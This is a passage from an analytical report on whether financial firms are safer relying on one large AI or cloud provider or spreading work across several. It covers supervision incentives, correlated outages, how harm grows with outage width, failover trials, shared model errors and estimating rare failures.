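Another objection is that supervision may lead firms to take less care. Suppose a provider is down for 88 hours a year, and a firm can buy an equally reliable, independent backup for the cost of 60 hours of outage. The backup saves about 87 hours, so the firm buys it. If supervision then halves the provider's downtime, the backup saves only about 44 hours, and the firm sensibly cancels it. The firm's own downtime rises from 53 minutes a year to 44 hours, and its outages now coincide with those of every other customer that made the same choice.

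Any improvement in the provider's reliability would have this effect, whether or not a regulator caused it. Supervision also tempts firms to assume that somebody else has done the checking. Regulators can prevent the loss by requiring backups for the most important services, so it matters that both regimes leave firms responsible for their own continuity.

The technology industry's trade body, techUK, has emphasised competition instead. On 25 November it published a paper on how more competition and choice among AI and cloud suppliers could help financial services grow (Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026)). More choice would make it easier to find a backup, but it would not change the incentives of the two firms that both picked provider A, since each would still choose what was best for itself.

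### What has happened so far

Two of the companies under UK oversight have already had serious outages. Google's London fault came on 20 October, about three months after oversight began, and Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. Three or four months is too short for supervision to have changed how either company builds its systems, so the outages don't show whether supervision works. The regulators did use their position to question Google about its fault.

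On 8 October, 12 days before the Google outage, financial firms and authorities finished SIMEX 26, a two-yearly exercise that this time simulated a worldwide disruption to cloud services. The Bank expects firms to act on the lessons, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). Firms could hardly have rebuilt their systems before the outage, but the exercise may have helped staff to respond.

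Supervision probably did not cause the neglect of exit plans found in the Bank and FCA's survey, since the UK regime was so new. A tested exit plan would have done little on 20 October anyway, because moving to another supplier takes weeks or months. Exit plans help when a provider retires a model, raises its prices or goes bankrupt. For a fault that lasts hours, a firm needs a second copy already running.

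One company that joined the UK list in November, the payments firm Form3, says it runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. Form3 is a hub that depends on other hubs. A regulator that inspects it can check the multi-cloud claim on behalf of every bank that uses it.

European regulators have less influence over decisions made outside Europe. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June, neither the EU nor the UK had put Anthropic under oversight. If they had, their rules could have required plans for an orderly end to the service, but no British or European authority could have overruled the American order.

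## Measurements that could decide the question

Researchers could measure how much more reliable the largest providers are than smaller ones, how often rival providers fail together, and how much worse one wide outage is than several narrow ones. Together, these determine whether depending on a few providers or on many leads to smaller losses from outages. Regulators have started to supervise the largest providers, but no one knows any of the three yet.

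### One example with three unknowns

The table compares one provider that serves everybody with five equal providers that are each down 1 per cent of the time, or 88 hours a year. If the single provider is 2.2 times more reliable, which is the gain from scale under the weaker Gordon–Loeb formula, it is down for 40 hours a year. The table expresses the yearly harm as hours of total outage, meaning hours in which every customer is down.

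| How harm grows with the share of customers down | One provider | Five, independent | Five, r = 0.1 | Five, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 40 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| As the share to the power of 1.5 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 54 |
| As the square of the share | 40 | 18 | 25 | 39 |

As the break-even factors implied, if harm grows as the square of the share affected, five independent providers are clearly better than one, but the two arrangements are about equal at a correlation of 0.3. If harm is proportional to the share affected, the single provider is better by a factor of 2.2 at any correlation.

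The power is easier to think about as the number of hours with a fifth of customers down that do as much harm as one hour with all of them down. That number is 5 if harm is proportional to the share of customers down, about 11 at a power of 1.5, and 25 if harm grows as the square of the share. If a single provider has a reliability advantage of 2.2, five independent providers are better when the number is above 11. If the five providers' outages have a correlation of 0.3, it has to be above about 23.

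### How much more reliable a large provider is

Incident counts from status pages are as hard to compare as availability figures. IsDown's *LLM Providers Status Report December 2025* counts 22 incidents at OpenAI and 20 at Anthropic that month, with each provider's incidents totaling more than 180 hours, or about a quarter of the month. Google Gemini, xAI and the smaller hosts Groq Cloud and Replicate reported none. IsDown warns that a provider with more incidents may only be reporting more openly. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that outside monitoring showed a short rise in Gemini API failures on 3 September 2026, while Google's public status page listed no matching incident.

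A better study would send the same short request to every provider each minute for a year instead of relying on status pages. Large clouds and small hosts can run the same open-weight model, so testing one would leave size as the main difference between them. The testers should also record how fast each host is growing, since growth seems to hurt reliability. The study would record plenty of outages, but with only ten hosts to compare, its conclusions about size would remain rough.

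Security breaches are rarer than outages, so researchers often study risk scores instead of breaches. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, to assess service providers whose failure could cause losses at many financial firms at once. About 55 per cent of these providers were in the high-risk category, compared with 27 per cent of the 100 largest American banks and 42 per cent of the 100 largest other financial institutions.

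That seems to contradict the claim that hubs are safer than their customers, but a hub can be classed as high-risk partly because it is a hub. A company counts as high-risk if it has both a low security score and a high exposure score, and the exposure score takes account of the company's size. A better test would compare only the security scores of large and small providers of the same service.

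### How often rivals fail together

The seven days on which both ChatGPT and Claude had an outage are too few to estimate a correlation, and days are too coarse a unit. Sending each service a request every minute would show how long they were down together. Researchers could compare that overlap with what they would expect for the same hour of the week and the same level of traffic, because Chu and colleagues found that incidents at all the services they studied peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific Time. OpenAI's monthly incident counts were also correlated with its counts up to three months earlier, so it would be safer to compare neighbouring weeks than to use yearly averages.

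If two providers' shared downtime came from many small faults, a year of data would easily distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from independent failures. But suppose each provider is down 0.5 per cent of the time, and all their shared downtime comes from one cloud failure lasting nearly three days about every five years. A one-year study would have about an 82 per cent chance of missing such a failure and finding a correlation near zero.

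If vendors disclosed their fault domains, customers could identify a shared supplier before it fails. After the outages of 3 September, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that vendors should be more open and that risk assessments should extend to the underlying infrastructure.

Providers may object that a list of their data centres would help attackers. They could give the real names to an auditor and publish only code letters, with the same letter for services that share a data centre. Outsiders could then check the lists by testing whether services with the same letter fail together more often than services with different letters. They would need to examine several kinds of fault, since a failed login and a stalled agent may have different causes, as IEEE ComSoc notes.

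Older cloud records can help a little, since they can show that two clouds failed in the same hour, but they seldom show why. *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automatically collects and analyses incident reports from AI services. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,087 reports from AWS, Azure and Google Cloud and used language models to extract details such as start and end times. The models were right 75 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. However, the three clouds' reports overlap only from 2019 to 2021, and the researchers extracted root causes only from Azure's 127 reports.

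### How steeply harm grows

Some of the best evidence on the harm from a hub's failure comes from a cyberattack on a technology company that served American banks. The company took its systems offline for several days, so its customers could not send payments through it to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) uses confidential payment records to compare the change in those banks' payments with the change at banks that did not use the company. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected all banks alike.

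On the first day, the failed provider's customers sent 33 per cent fewer payments than the other banks, and 46 per cent less by value. They could send payments only because they switched to slower, more manual ways of reaching Fedwire, which reduced the damage from a potential 0.7 per cent of all Fedwire payments to 0.32 per cent. None of these backups was a second supplier. Banks that had never used the provider were also harmed, because they received less money than usual and had to borrow or draw on their reserves. A study that counts only the failed provider's customers will therefore underestimate the harm.

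The next time a model provider fails, researchers could use the same method to compare three groups before and during the outage: the provider's customers with working failover, its customers without it, and firms that use other providers. The study should count finished tasks, because gateways are designed to return a response, and Pandey and Singh point out that a response does not mean the conversation survives. A firm would count as having working failover only if its agents had recently finished real tasks on the backup.

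Firms with failover may simply be better run, so comparing them with other firms may not isolate the effect of failover. In the published version of the bank study, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) report that large banks performed better during the attack. A gateway company could avoid this problem by offering free failover to volunteers, turning it on for a randomly chosen half, and comparing the two groups during outages. The big services have several incidents a month, so the company would not have to wait long for data.

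That trial would measure the value of failover, but not how harm grows with the width of an outage. Measuring that growth requires data on the loss per affected firm in outages of different widths. If the loss per firm stays the same, total harm is proportional to the share of firms affected. If total harm grows as the square of that share, the loss per firm doubles when the outage is twice as wide. If it grows as the 1.5 power, the loss per firm rises by about 41 per cent.

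Existing studies of AI outages do not measure whether a wider outage harms each user more. Singapore Management University reports that stock trading volume was roughly 10 per cent below average during ChatGPT outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that retail trading fell by 5.6 per cent during outages, with no significant effect in a placebo test. Both compare outages of one provider with normal times, so they show only that people depend on the service. A fall in trading is also not necessarily a loss.

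Models of the banking system suggest that harm can grow steeply. Finextra's *Bank cyberattack could hit whole financial system* describes research in which an attack on one of the five largest American banks affects more than a third of the network's assets. If other banks responded by hoarding cash, they would hold back payments worth more than 2.5 times daily GDP. The result depends heavily on how banks are assumed to react, and in a real attack, extended Fedwire hours and backup methods prevented wider contagion. But the company attacked had customers who handled only a small share of payments. The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare had much wider effects. Fliegelman and Stemp's *The Cyberattack on Change Healthcare* reports that it disrupted operations and payments across the entire healthcare sector.

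Firms could collect the missing data with a drill. A group of firms in one industry would agree that 5 per cent of them will block the same provider on the same morning, then repeat the drill with 10 and 20 per cent. The organisers would measure the losses of the blocked firms and their trading partners. Staff who know about a drill can prepare for it, so the results would probably understate the harm from a real outage, and nobody would volunteer for a drill that blocked every firm.

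### Fixes and shared errors

The studies of patching cover older software and provide little evidence about hosted AI services. Without the vendors' help, researchers could measure how quickly flaws in these services are fixed. After finding an attack that works on several vendors' services, they would report it to all of those vendors on the same day, then retry harmless versions until they stop working. The elapsed time would include both writing and installing the fix. Repeating this for many flaws would give a patch half-life for vendors of each size. The researchers would need to vary the attack, since a vendor could block one exact test and leave the flaw open.

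A table with every vendor along both sides would measure shared errors. Each cell would give the chance that two vendors' models fail in the same way when both fail a task. Kim and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions, but their result may not hold for agents' work. The tasks should be ones that agents actually do, and they should stay unpublished so that vendors cannot train on them. Testers should repeat the measurement with every major release. Human experts should attempt some of the same tasks, to show which shared errors arise only because a task is hard or ambiguous. A second table would record how many of the attacks that beat one vendor's model also beat each of the others without changes.

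Market shares can turn the first table into a single number. Five equal vendors have an H of 0.20. If their models choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, as on the Helm leaderboard, two randomly chosen agents that are both wrong will agree with probability

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68

This assumes that agents on the same model always make the same mistake. Models that picked wrong options at random on the same questions would score about 0.47, so 0.68 is worse than chance but well below the score of 1 for a monopoly.

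### Varying the number of models

Researchers can rarely change the number of providers while keeping everything else the same. Hodel and West (2025) did so on a small scale in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They studied *model collapse*, the loss of quality that occurs when language models train repeatedly on model-written text.

Hodel and West created groups of one, two, four and 16 models. All started as identical copies of a small language model with about 125 million parameters. Every group had the same total amount of training text and computing, so each model in a group of four trained on a quarter of the text. In the first round, the models trained on real text from a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models then generated new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the models in the group for the next round.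 They repeated this for ten rounds, testing every model on the same real text. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

They measured diversity with an index from ecology, the Hill–Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + …))

where each w is one model's share. Like 1/H, it gives an effective number of models. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 2.8, compared with 2.6 for 1/H. In the experiment the shares were equal, so D was simply the number of models.

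More diversity helped only up to a point, which depended on the number of rounds and the size of the model. A single model was best if the process stopped after two or three rounds. Over all ten rounds, four models had the best average score, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. The optimal number kept rising when Hodel and West ran 20 rounds. With a model nearly three times as large, it was 16 after ten rounds. That was the largest number they tried, so the true optimum may have been higher. Mixing in 10 per cent real text each round improved the scores but barely changed the optimal number.

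Splitting the text changed both the number of models and how much text each one trained on. Hodel and West argue that a large share of poor text does harm in later rounds, which may explain part of the single model's decline. The index also does not measure how different the models are. In further tests, adding similar models did not prevent collapse, but combining models from two families worked better than combining two from the same family.

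The experiment involved neither outages nor attacks, and its models are tiny by current standards, so its optimum of four is not evidence of how many AI providers the world needs. Researchers could still adapt its design. They would fix a set of agents, their tasks and the total budget for security and reliability, then divide the agents among one, two, four, eight and 16 simulated providers. Each time, they would introduce the same kinds of faults and attacks and count the tasks left unfinished or done incorrectly. The test should also run for longer, because the single model in the experiment looked best at first.

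### What would count against each position

Both sides could explain away almost any result after seeing it, so they should agree on the thresholds first. The table compares, for example, one provider with five. The harm thresholds assume that the large provider is 2.2 times more reliable.

| Measurement | Would count against relying on one large provider | Would count against spreading agents over several |
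|---|---|---|
| Downtime of hosts running the same model | Large hosts are down as often as small ones | Large hosts are down less than a fifth as often |
| Overlap between rivals' outages | No more than chance predicts | A correlation well above 0.3 |
| Harm of one hour of total outage | More than 25 hours with a fifth of customers down | Less than 11 such hours |
| Randomised failover trial | Firms with failover finish nearly all their work | Firms with failover finish no more than the others |
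| Time until a reported attack stops working | Large vendors take longer | Small vendors take several times as long |
| Shared errors and attacks | Few carry over from one vendor to another | Most carry over |

One measurement is rarely enough to decide the question. If a large provider is down less than a fifth as often as its smaller rivals, relying on it is the better choice even if the rivals fail independently, unless harm grows faster than the square of the outage's size. A correlation above 0.3 between providers' failures weakens the case for using several, but it would not justify relying on a large provider that is no more reliable than the small ones. The failover trial tests whether using several providers causes so much trouble that the backup is useless.

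### Failures too rare to count

Counting past failures cannot settle how likely the worst ones are. Suppose the single provider in the example also has a 1-in-20 chance each year of a failure that lasts a month. That adds an average of about 37 hours a year, raising its expected harm from 40 to 76 hours. It had tied with five independent providers at a power of 1.5, but now it does clearly worse, even if each of the five runs the same risk. There is an 86 per cent chance that three years of records would contain no such failure. It would take nearly 60 years without one to be 95 per cent sure that the yearly chance is below 1 in 20, and by then the provider would be running completely different systems.

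Near-miss reports offer a way to estimate rare events from common ones. A near miss is an event in which one safeguard fails and another prevents the harm. Suppose 20 faulty updates a year get past a provider's tests. Its staged rollout misses one in 50 of these, and its engineers fail to reverse one in 20 of the ones that get through. The expected number of disasters is

20 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.02 a year

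or one every 50 years. Each of the three figures is much easier to estimate than the final one. But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and a loss of telemetry like the one at GitHub in February 2026 could disable several at once. Providers also have little reason to publish near misses, because a company that reports more of them looks worse than one that stays quiet. A confidential register, run by a regulator or an independent body, would reduce that problem.

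Stress tests can model failures worse than any that have happened so far. Chang and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations of losses at 200 large financial institutions. In the worst one in 1,000 cases, attacks on shared providers caused losses up to about 60 times as large as those from routine incidents, mostly by interrupting business. The simulations don't include losses spreading from one institution to another, so the real figure could be higher. The researchers also could not observe how well each institution would cope.

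In 2023, the same CyberCube software helped create the first cyber catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a very large attack. The prices of such bonds may partly reflect the model's assumptions, so they are a weak check on it.

A stress test of AI providers could start from the published fault domains. Testers would switch off each one in a simulation, then count the agents that stop and the agents that were waiting for their output. They would still have to guess how often each domain fails, but they could find which ones have no backup.
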